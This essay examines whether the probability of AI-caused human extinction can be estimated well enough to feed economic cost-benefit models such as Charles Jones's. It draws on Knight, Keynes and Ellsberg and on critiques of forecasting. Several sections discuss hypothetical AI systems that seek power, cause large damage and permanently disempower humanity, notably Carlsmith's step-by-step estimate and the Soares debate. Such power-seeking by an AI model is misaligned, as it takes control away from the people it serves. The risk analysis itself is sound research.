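# Can the probability of AI-caused extinction be measured well enough to use in economic models?

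## How an economic model uses a probability of extinction

Economists have begun to build models that weigh the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) against the chance that it ends human life. The main benefit is growth, because machines able to do research might raise living standards far faster than the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for the past 150 years. Economists consider two ways that AI could cause extinction. Somebody might use it to design a virus that kills everyone, or an AI more capable than people, with aims that conflict with theirs, might kill everyone itself. To weigh the growth against the danger, the modeller needs a probability of extinction, but there are no past cases from which to estimate one. Critics reply that nobody can know this number, so the model's advice only repeats the modeller's assumptions. The question is whether they are right and,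 if so, how much of the economics depends on the number.

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (working paper 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), provides a simple example. In its first model, consumption per person grows by 10% for each year that people run the AI, but each of those years also carries a fixed probability, δ, that the AI kills everyone. Jones tries values of 1% and 2% a year for δ. He calls them "completely made up" and chose them to illustrate the trade-off between growth and extinction risk.

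If the yearly extinction rate is δ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), so the total extinction risk over ten years is about 9.5% at 1% a year and about 18% at 2% a year. Jones's second model instead uses a one-time extinction probability that applies at the moment of adoption. Both appear in the literature as "the risk", but a yearly rate of 1% implies a much higher total risk over ten years than a one-time probability of 1%.

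### The planner and what the planner values

In Jones's model, an imaginary social planner decides for the whole population by picking the option with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is, and expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of something worth 500 therefore counts the same as a certain 50. Jones points out that the planner sees no difference between losing a tenth of the population for certain and running a 10% chance of losing everyone, because each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. Many people feel that risking everyone is much worse, and Jones grants that a planner who shared this feeling might accept less risk.

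The planner also has to add up welfare over time. Economists normally discount future welfare, giving each year slightly less weight than the year before. According to Tom Houlden's 2024 summary of the paper for non-economists, the United States and Britain use discount rates of roughly 2% to 4% a year. At 2%, a benefit fifty years away counts for about 37% of the same benefit today, and a benefit that recurs every year forever is worth fifty times its yearly value. Without discounting, its value would be infinite. The choice of rate matters more here than in most policy problems because extinction eliminates welfare in every future year, and the rate determines how large that loss is.

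Then there is the value of getting richer. A second car does less for its owner than the first did, and a tenth does almost nothing. The risk aversion coefficient, γ, sets how fast extra consumption loses value in this way. Jones uses a standard formula for the utility of a year of life at consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, which economists call log utility. The formula includes the constant ū because Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative, so without a positive constant, being alive would have lower utility than being dead.

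To find ū, Jones needs evidence on how much people value staying alive compared with consuming more. Economists get this from the value of a statistical life, which is what people give up for a small cut in the risk of death, scaled up to one whole death avoided. If people will each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then ten thousand of them pay $10 million between them and on average one of them lives who would have died. Ten million dollars is about the figure in American practice: Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies routinely use that much or more when they set safety policy. Spread over the forty years that a 40-year-old might have left, it comes to $250,000 for each year of life. In the 2023 paper Jones divides this by consumption of about $40,000 per person and concludes that a year of life is worth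 roughly six years of consumption. (The later paper puts consumption at $56,000, which would bring the ratio down to about four and a half.)

The value of 6 determines ū. If average consumption today is 1 and a year of life today has a utility of 6, the formula gives the following utilities as people get richer.

| Consumption, relative to today | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
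| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| without limit | without limit | 7.0 | 6.5 |

With γ at 2, the second term of the formula is −1/c. This term shrinks towards zero as consumption rises, so utility rises towards ū, which is 7, but never exceeds it. Utility has a ceiling for any γ above 1, and economists call such utility bounded. A person a hundred times richer than today's average American is nearly at the ceiling, but gets only a sixth more utility from a year of life than the average American does. Under log utility, where γ is 1, there is no ceiling, so a large enough rise in consumption can make up for almost any risk of death. Someone who sets γ at 2 or 3 will therefore accept far less risk to everyone's lives than someone who sets it at 1, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

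### Where the extinction probability enters

In Jones's second model the planner chooses once, between adopting the AI for good and never adopting it. Adoption brings faster growth, and in some versions longer lives. It also brings the one-time extinction probability δ, and the gamble takes place immediately. Since extinction leaves a welfare of zero, the planner should adopt the AI if

(1 − δ) × welfare with the AI > welfare without it.

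Here "welfare" means the discounted sum of everybody's utility from now on. Some of Jones's baseline values show how the inequality behaves. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption grows by 2% a year without the AI and by 10% a year with it. Ordinary mortality is 1% a year in both cases and is included in the planner's discount rate of 2%. For each person now alive, welfare is then about 325 without the AI and about 342 with it, in units of one year's average consumption today. Adopting the AI therefore offers a gain of about 17 but risks the loss of all future welfare.

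If the one-time probability of extinction, δ, is 1%, expected welfare with the AI is 0.99 × 342, or about 338. This is more than 325, so the planner adopts the AI. If δ is 10%, expected welfare is about 308, and the planner refuses. The planner is indifferent at a cutoff, δ*, between these two probabilities. Jones solves for the cutoff in this model to avoid having to assume a value for δ.

The other inputs are also open to dispute. Economists disagree about γ and discount rates, and the value of a year of life depends on the consumption figure in the denominator. But anyone who doubts the $10 million can argue about how to read the evidence on what people give up for safety. There is no such evidence for the 1% and the 2% a year, as Jones himself says.

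Other models take the arrival of AI as given and are used to calculate how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025) assumes a one-time extinction probability of 1% if nobody spends anything on safety, and calculates what share of national income it would be worth paying to lower that probability. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate both how much risk a planner would tolerate for the sake of growth and how much the planner would pay to avoid it.

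The papers differ in how far they offer policy advice. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones says he is not seeking an exact answer, because it depends on parameters that economists "cannot precisely quantify". *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an account of the work from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford, reports his warning that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. An objection to policy advice therefore has little force against that paper. The papers on spending go further. Jones writes in 2025 that society is very likely investing too little in reducing the risk, and this time he calls 1% over two decades a reasonable benchmark, citing a survey of AI researchers. Growiec and Prettner find "an alarming underinvestment" in safety research. These claims about what governments and companies ought to do require the probability of extinction to be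 above some minimum.

### The objection as an argument

Different writers have made different parts of the objection, and it is easier to test with the steps written out.

1. A model that weighs the benefits of AI against extinction needs an extinction probability as an input.
2. An input may guide public policy only if people other than the modeller can check its basis.
3. No method supplies a checkable basis for the probability that AI causes human extinction.
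4. Within the range of probabilities that this leaves open, the model's advice changes greatly.

Therefore the model's advice should not guide public policy.

The first premise comes from the modellers. Jones presented an early version in May 2023 at an online seminar run from Princeton. According to the summary by Markus Academy (2023), the simple model "requires calibrating the existential risk", which means choosing a value for the risk to match outside evidence.

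Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt most claims of catastrophic AI risk, defend the second and third premises in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They take the second from political philosophy and write that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids companies to release their models openly, it burdens the companies and their users, and it owes them more of an explanation than a forecaster's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this only to public policy and do not object to academics making such forecasts or firms using them. For the third premise, they argue that past frequencies, theory and personal judgement all fail to support a figure. They describe this as an empirical finding, which better evidence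 could in principle overturn. They repeat the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, where they call cost-benefit analysis with such probabilities "unviable".

Jones also provides the best evidence for the fourth premise. He reports that under log utility, raising the extinction risk from 1% to 2% a year changes the optimal choice from running the AI for decades to never switching it on.

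The conclusion does not imply that AI is safe, that extinction is unlikely, or that governments should leave AI companies alone. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, but they need further arguments to support that position. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely could accept all four premises and still want governments to act, for reasons that don't depend on an expected-utility calculation.

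The argument depends on all of its premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. The first fails if an economist can get something useful out of a model without assuming a value for δ, as Jones tries to do with the cutoff. Someone might agree that every published figure is a guess and still reject the second, arguing that a government that has to decide anyway should use the best guess it can get. The fourth fails if every probability in the open range leads to the same advice, because then nobody needs to choose among them. It may also hold for one decision and fail for another. Whether to adopt the AI at all might depend on whether the one-time extinction probability is 1% or 10%, while a modest safety budget could be worth having at both. In that case the objection would defeat the adoption models but not all of the spending models.

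The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the least clear of the four. Saying that a probability has no checkable basis could mean that a correct figure exists but nobody has a way to find it, or that no correct figure exists for an event like this.

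## What it means for a probability to be unmeasurable

The idea that some probabilities cannot be measured entered economics largely through the American economist Frank Knight. He wanted to explain why firms make any profit, since perfect competition should eliminate it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he argued that profits survive because businesses face a kind of uncertainty that they cannot turn into a predictable cost. To identify this uncertainty, he sorted probabilities into three kinds by where they come from.

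The economist Frank Knight divides probabilities into three kinds. The first comes from known odds. Anyone can work out that a perfect die lands on six one time in six without throwing it. The second comes from counting. An insurer predicts how many buildings in a city will burn next year from how many burned in the past, because nobody can calculate the number from first principles. In an example Knight borrows, a champagne producer who knows what share of his bottles will burst treats the loss as a cost like any other. Knight calls the third kind estimates. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory does some sums and forms a view of how likely the expansion is to pay. He has no known odds to work from, and too few expansions resemble his for a count to help. Knight uses "risk" where people can calculate or count the odds, and "uncertainty" for the manufacturer's position.

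Counting and estimating differ in degree. Knight concedes that nothing is absolutely unique, so a statistician could always find some class to put the factory in. He also describes how underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured businesses against the postponement of a coronation and guaranteed the weather in places that had no weather records. Their rates were close to guesswork, but if the underwriters were competent and cautious, their errors tended to cancel out over many policies. Insurers cannot pool the risk of human extinction in this way, because extinction can happen only once.

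Knight thinks there is no correct figure for the manufacturer to find. The chance of rolling a six is "really" one in six, but he says that the notion of an objective probability does not apply to a business decision of this sort. He insists, however, that people do form probabilities in such cases. They also judge how far to trust those probabilities, and this second judgement affects what they do as much as the first.

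Knight's work gives the objection only limited support. He wrote that when a decision stands entirely alone, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He also wrote that decisions hardly ever stand alone, except perhaps when a person's whole fortune or life is at stake. Extinction is the clearest case of such a stake, so on Knight's account a planner facing it would treat an estimate much as he would treat known odds. Defenders of the objection can still reply that it concerns what a government owes to people who do not share its estimate, which Knight was not discussing.

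### The weight of the evidence

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. He distinguished the probability that evidence gives to a conclusion from what he called weight, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but in Keynes's view it always adds weight.

Suppose a woman has tossed an ordinary coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads, so she puts the chance of heads at one half. She then picks up a badly bent coin that she has never tossed and, with no idea which side it favours, again says one half. Each coin now lands heads five times in a row. If she began by treating every possible bias as equally likely for both coins, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 50.2% for the ordinary coin and 86% for the bent one. Only her first estimate for the ordinary coin rested on much evidence,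 but an economic model that takes a single probability as input would treat both initial estimates the same way.

In his *General Theory* of 1936, Keynes warned against relying heavily on matters that are "very uncertain". *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points out that he distinguished this from "very improbable" in a footnote, which referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article defending the book, Keynes gave as examples the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the date when a new invention would become obsolete. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability in such cases, and that "We simply do not know." Because people have to act anyway, he argued, they behave as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and summed the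 results. He accused the economics of his day of also pretending that such probabilities could be calculated.

His claim that evidence always adds weight has critics. According to *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments*, the philosopher Jochen Runde argues that a new finding can reveal that the existing evidence was more limited than people thought. That could easily happen with a new technology. If a test showed an AI system behaving in a way nobody had considered, researchers might have more data but less reason to trust their estimates.

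### What Knight meant by uncertainty

For decades economists read Knight as saying that people facing uncertainty have no probabilities in mind. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, call this a misreading. They argue that Knight shared the modern view that people always act as if they held subjective probabilities, and that by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. This can happen through moral hazard, where insured people take less care, or through adverse selection, where the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy insurance.

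Knight's text supports the first half of this reading better than the second. He says outright that businessmen put probabilities on their own judgements, and he doubts that anyone will insure those judgements, partly because of moral hazard. But he also finds moral hazard in fire insurance, and he counts fire as a measurable risk. He says a business decision is uninsurable because it is unmeasurable, and unmeasurable because it belongs to no usable class of similar cases. The failure of insurance therefore looks more like a result of uncertainty than its definition.

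People do hold probabilities for AI extinction, and neither reading supports the claim that they can't. Knight denies that such a probability is based on odds or frequencies. That denial bears directly on the objection's third premise, that no method supplies a checkable basis.

### Ellsberg's urn

Whether people really act as if they had a probability for everything is something one can test. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, proposed a way to do it. Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, and he later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers. His urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody tells the player. The player draws one ball at random and can win $100. (The letters for the bets are added here.)

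| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D. Very often they picked A and then D, the two bets with known chances. Each choice seems sensible, but no single probability fits both. Let p be the player's probability of drawing black, which makes the probability of yellow 2/3 − p. Preferring A to B implies that p is less than 1/3. Bet C wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − p), or 1 − p, so preferring D implies that 2/3 is greater than 1 − p. That makes p greater than 1/3, which contradicts the first choice. A dislike of risk does not explain the choices, because every bet pays $100 or nothing, and a player with a definite p would therefore want only the higher chance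 of winning.

Ellsberg also tried a version with two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and one with an unknown mixture. He later found out that Knight had discussed almost the same case. Knight thought that a man who did not know the mixture would have to bet as if the colours were equally likely. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they wanted to draw from the urn whose contents they knew. Telling them that a sample of two balls from the other urn had contained one red and one black made them only a little less reluctant to draw from it.

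Ellsberg informally questioned colleagues and acquaintances, many of them specialists, though he cites a similar experiment by the economist John Chipman that gave much the same result. Some respondents, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the standard theory. Others noticed that they had broken its rules, thought it over and stood by their choices. They included Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate. Their answers therefore show that reasonable people do not always act on one probability, but do not settle whether they should.

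Ellsberg called what the players disliked "ambiguity". It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far the sources agree. He expected to find it where evidence is scarce or conflicting and people have little confidence in their own estimates, and gave the results of research and development as an example. AI-caused extinction fits this description well. But the urn is an unusually mild case of ignorance, because the player knows every colour it contains and anyone could empty it and count the balls.

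### Five claims in one word

A critic who calls the probability of AI-caused extinction unmeasurable might mean any of five things. The table includes other events for comparison, to make the five claims easier to tell apart. A large asteroid here means one big enough to threaten civilisation.

| Claim | Coin toss | Large asteroid impact | A country leaving the euro | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
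| No frequency exists | false | false | true | true |
| Informed people do not agree | false | mostly false | true | true |
| The evidence supports only a range | false | true, within known limits | true | true, without known limits |
| A little more evidence would move the number greatly | false | false for the average rate | true | probably true |
| Nobody can list the possible outcomes | false | false | true of the consequences | true of the ways it could happen |

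**No frequency exists.** When there is no record of how often an event happens, an analyst can look for another basis for its probability, such as a physical theory or a wider class of cases. Nobody in recorded history has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but craters and surveys of the sky give a rate. No country has left the euro, but other currency unions have broken up, as the Czech and Slovak one did in 1993, and an analyst can start from those if she is willing to treat them as similar. If a missing frequency were enough to rule out a probability, governments could not use one for anything that had never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it is not enough, which is why they go on to argue that theory and personal judgement fail too.

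Informed people disagree about the chance that AI causes human extinction, with published estimates running from well below 1% to above 10%. Such wide disagreement should lower anyone's confidence, but it does not prove that nobody has good grounds for a figure. It helps to find out why the estimates differ, because that affects whether discussion can narrow the gap. If two analysts disagree about the euro because one has been reading bond prices and the other opinion polls, they can share what they know and should move closer together. If they have the same information but started from different priors, talking may achieve little. Even agreement would not show that an estimate is sound, since a whole profession can share the same mistake.

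When the evidence supports only a range, the modeller can run the whole range through the calculation and see whether the advice stays the same. Jones's planner adopted the AI at a one-time extinction probability of 1% and refused it at 10%, so the advice would be clear for a range of 0.1% to 1% but not for a range of 1% to 10%. The ends of the range are hard to find. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of drawing black cannot be more than two thirds, because thirty of the ninety balls are red. The cratering record limits the asteroid rate in a similar way. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI extinction, so the limits are themselves estimates of Knight's third kind. Replacing a doubtful number with a doubtful range is more honest, but it does not by itself give other people something to check.

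**A little more evidence would change the number greatly.** The bent coin had this problem, which a few tosses before betting would address. When astronomers first spot an asteroid, a few more nights of observation can lower its estimated chance of hitting the Earth from a few per cent to almost nothing. Investors' fears of a euro break-up also eased soon after Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, promised in July 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. An unstable probability is a reason to gather more evidence and delay irreversible decisions. Jones's one-time model leaves out both options, since its planner cannot wait. It is less clear how much further evidence would help with AI. Researchers can study only existing systems, and they disagree about how much the behaviour of those systems reveals about more capable ones.

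**Nobody can list the possible outcomes.** The economists John Kay and Mervyn King (2020) call this "radical uncertainty". Knight had touched on it when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Townsend et al. (2024) go further and interpret his true uncertainty as uncertainty about what is possible. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to frontier AI, the most capable systems. They contrast it with a new drug, where regulators may not know how often the drug will damage the liver but do know what liver damage is and how to test for it. With frontier AI, they argue, many of the possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined, so nobody can yet assign them a probability.

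That argument is strong for AI harms in general but weaker for extinction, because the only two possible outcomes are that people die out or that they do not. However, nobody can list every way AI might cause extinction, so analysts cannot estimate its probability by adding up the probabilities of each way. Suppose an analyst describes three ways, no two of which could happen together, and gives them probabilities of 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. Even if all three figures are right, their sum of 0.6% is only a minimum. The ways she missed might add almost nothing, or they might add ten times that sum.

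Carpenter and colleagues want to reduce the unimagined part by having one team continually write detailed scenarios of catastrophe, while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is. In their mathematical model, this improves on looking only at harms that have already happened, though they do not claim that it removes the deeper uncertainty. Their precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and to estimate the resulting claims for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The insurers did not have to estimate how likely the attack was, whereas for extinction the size of the loss is clear enough and the likelihood is missing.

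## Three ways to estimate a probability, and why each is disputed for AI extinction

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor defend the third premise, that the probability of extinction has no checkable basis, by elimination. They argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by counting how often similar things have happened, deriving the probability from a theory of how the event comes about, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think all three methods fail for AI extinction. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and object only to using probabilities of AI extinction in policy.

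### Past frequency

A car insurer predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a set of past cases the reference class. The insurer has to choose whether to include everyone in the same city or only people of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI extinction, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and accidents that killed many people, but these are much less similar to the event they are trying to predict.

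Animal extinctions are at least examples of the right outcome. If a typical mammal species lasts a million years, its chance of dying out in any one century is about 1 in 10,000. An analyst who counted only species that had to compete with humans would get a much higher figure, and the data don't show which class is the better comparison. Neither class contains a species that designed its own competitor. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, raises this difficulty in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He finds the comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans, suggestive, but notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of how they build AI.

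Industrial revolutions show how economies change when machines take over human work, which may help with the growth side of a model like Jones's. They reveal little about extinction, because there have been very few of them, people survived them all, and nobody would be left to record one that ended in extinction. Even if each had a 63% chance of causing extinction, people would survive three in a row about one time in twenty.

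Events that kill many people have left far more data. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, discusses an extrapolation from terrorist attacks. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years and found that attacks became rarer in a regular way as the death toll rose. If that pattern held up to the whole human population, the chance of an attack causing extinction in the next fifty years would be 3 in a billion. titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The data cover death tolls across about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation adds another seven. If the trend curved downward very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller, and the slope had already varied a good deal within the fifty years. A similar dataset of deaths caused by AI would contain far fewer cases, all involving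 today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

Some safety engineers have looked for closer cases. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), they examine cases in which people lost control of a control system that included an AI component. They acknowledge that this is not the same as a general loss of control of frontier AI.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, defends using reference classes even for events that look unique. He says a forecaster could treat Greece leaving the euro, for example, as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. He takes the same view of the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that no class is ever clearly correct, but they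 reply that Tetlock's events are far less unusual than AI extinction. They say most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that the classes tried so far contain no information about either.

That reply is persuasive for the event as a whole. At least two of Tetlock's reference classes for Greece involve governments abandoning an arrangement they had agreed to, so they share a mechanism with the case he wants to predict. Animal extinctions and terrorist attacks share little with AI extinction except the deaths. But a class that is a poor guide to the whole event may still help with part of it. The history of nuclear accidents, for example, is evidence about how governments respond to a frightening failure.

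### Theory

A good theory can give the probability of an event without any record of it happening before. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of a Conan Doyle story in which Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Real risks are rarely this simple, but Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for one extinction risk, asteroid impact.

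Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, in round numbers, that one impact a year releases at least a certain amount of energy, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts six times rarer. An impact a million times as energetic would happen about once in 47,000 years, or a chance of about 0.2% a century. (If each step made impacts seven times rarer, the answer would be once in 118,000 years, so this rate has to be accurate.) Scientists can use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Combining that energy with the frequency of impacts gives the probability of a global catastrophe that nobody has ever observed.

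Even this calculation doesn't give a probability of extinction because, as titotal points out, nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would deflect the asteroid. An analyst can at least calculate the risk if nobody acts. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that this is impossible for AI. AI exists only because people build it, and making it do what its users want is part of making a good product, so it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean. The 1% in Jones's model of safety spending is an estimate of the risk with no such effort.

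Researchers have tried to develop a theory for AI. Several forecasts assume that an AI as capable as a person will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption bears on when such an AI might arrive, not on whether people would lose control of it. Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. The philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to these proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Even a sound proof about most possible goals would not give a probability of catastrophe, because that depends on which goals training produces and whether people notice a problem in time.

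Carlsmith breaks the catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and military strategy. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the steps above it having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
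|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
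| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the report in April 2021 with an overall estimate of about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that he now put the risk above 10%.

An economic model can't use either figure directly as δ. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future, and people might survive such an event. He also leaves out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, such as a deliberately engineered virus. His 5% is a one-time probability covering about fifty years. Spread evenly over that period, it comes to about 0.1% a year, a tenth of the lower yearly rate that Jones tried.

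Critics have focused on the multiplication, which is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but people find that hard to do. Suppose that building safe AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90% chance of going wrong if safety is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers each failure separately will estimate 50% for each and multiply to get 12.5% for all three. The correct answer is 36.5%, because each failure makes it more likely that safety is hard. After one failure, the probability of the next rises to 82%, and after two, the probability of the last is 89%.

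In 2015, for example, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had an even chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages was likely to survive the later ones too.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, suspects Carlsmith of the same mistake. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain choose numbers near 50%, so multiplying six steps tends to give about 1.6%, and three steps about 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-step version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%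 also multiply to about 5%. But he had made the numbers agree across the versions, so this was a weak test. Soares's own rough numbers gave 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he was watching for the effect.

The estimate also depends on whether catastrophe or survival is split into required conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Carlsmith's catastrophe needs all six conditions, while Soares thinks any of several conditions could cause one. With five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10% probability, the chance of at least one happening would be 41%. To illustrate the reversed argument, Soares supposes that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance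 of survival is 22.5%.

Carlsmith replies that people might well survive without all three. He also thinks that some claims do consist of many parts, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. A forecaster who refuses to split up such a claim will overestimate its probability. He accepts that his steps do not cover every way AI could take power, and would add a percentage point or two for the rest. But he suspects that detailed visions of the future like his own usually turn out to be wrong. The multiplication could therefore mislead in either direction, and choosing the right number of steps takes judgement.

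The steps do show where people disagree. Soares gives a 90% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build and a 95% chance that the damage will grow into a permanent loss of power, while Carlsmith gives 40% for each. These two steps account for most of the gap between Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% and Soares's 69%. Part of the disagreement is about how governments would react to an early disaster. Carlsmith points to the response to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Soares points out that even after Covid-19, governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. There is no agreed way to choose between these reference classes.

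The decomposition's structure is logical enough, but every number in it is a judgement, so it is not a theory in the way that the asteroid calculation is. Carlsmith calls the result "highly-unstable". When he put low and high estimates into the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. A change of that size reversed the decision of Jones's planner.

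### Judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor deny that judgement is a separate method. They argue that a forecaster's judgement must draw on past cases or on a theory, and that a forecaster who offers only a number has merely avoided explaining it. This goes too far as a general claim. If an experienced nurse senses that a patient is about to get worse, and she is usually right about this, her record gives her colleagues good reason to listen even if she can't say why. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records have proved invaluable in forecasting geopolitical events, but they do not think skill at predicting elections carries over to extinction.

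Because the forecasters have no relevant track record, a sceptic can only examine their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament and found that the participants were not using quantitative models. Some imagined that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Others thought that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

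Several of titotal's eight reasons concern what happens when people have to produce a number anyway. Most people do not know Tanzania's population, but they can rule out twenty billion, and they can rule out ten thousand because they would have heard if the country were that small. A probability of extinction has no such limits except zero and one, so an estimate can be wrong by a factor of a million.

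The wording of the question can also change the answer enormously. In one survey, college graduates gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, researchers showed people from the same sample some unlikely events for comparison, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. The result shows that an answer may reflect little fixed belief, though people who have spent years on the subject may be harder to sway than these members of the public.

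People can also misjudge a probability by trying not to be overconfident. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend therefore says 5%, but the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. People also can't assume that their errors are independent and will cancel out. If a respected researcher guesses 5%, others may treat that as the moderate view, and later agreement will partly reflect her guess.

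Narayanan and Kapoor think such biases mostly inflate the estimates, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. titotal also mentions some that lower them, such as the tendency to expect the future to resemble the present. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so nobody can confidently correct for them.

Even with a better model, a forecaster would need judgement to allow for the model being wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this allowance often makes up most of the estimate for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a model puts a risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the risk is really 10%. The overall probability is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the allowance. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no model can calculate its own chance of being wrong, so forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice will always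 have to guess it.

### Recent attempts to measure the risk

The Reactor Safety Study, which American regulators published in 1975, estimated the chance of nuclear disasters that were too rare to estimate from past accidents. It broke each disaster down into smaller failures, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in a hundred attempts, both will fail together once in ten thousand, provided that no shared cause, such as a flood, disables both. Carlsmith's method is similar, but its inputs can't be measured through repeated tests, as pump failure rates can.

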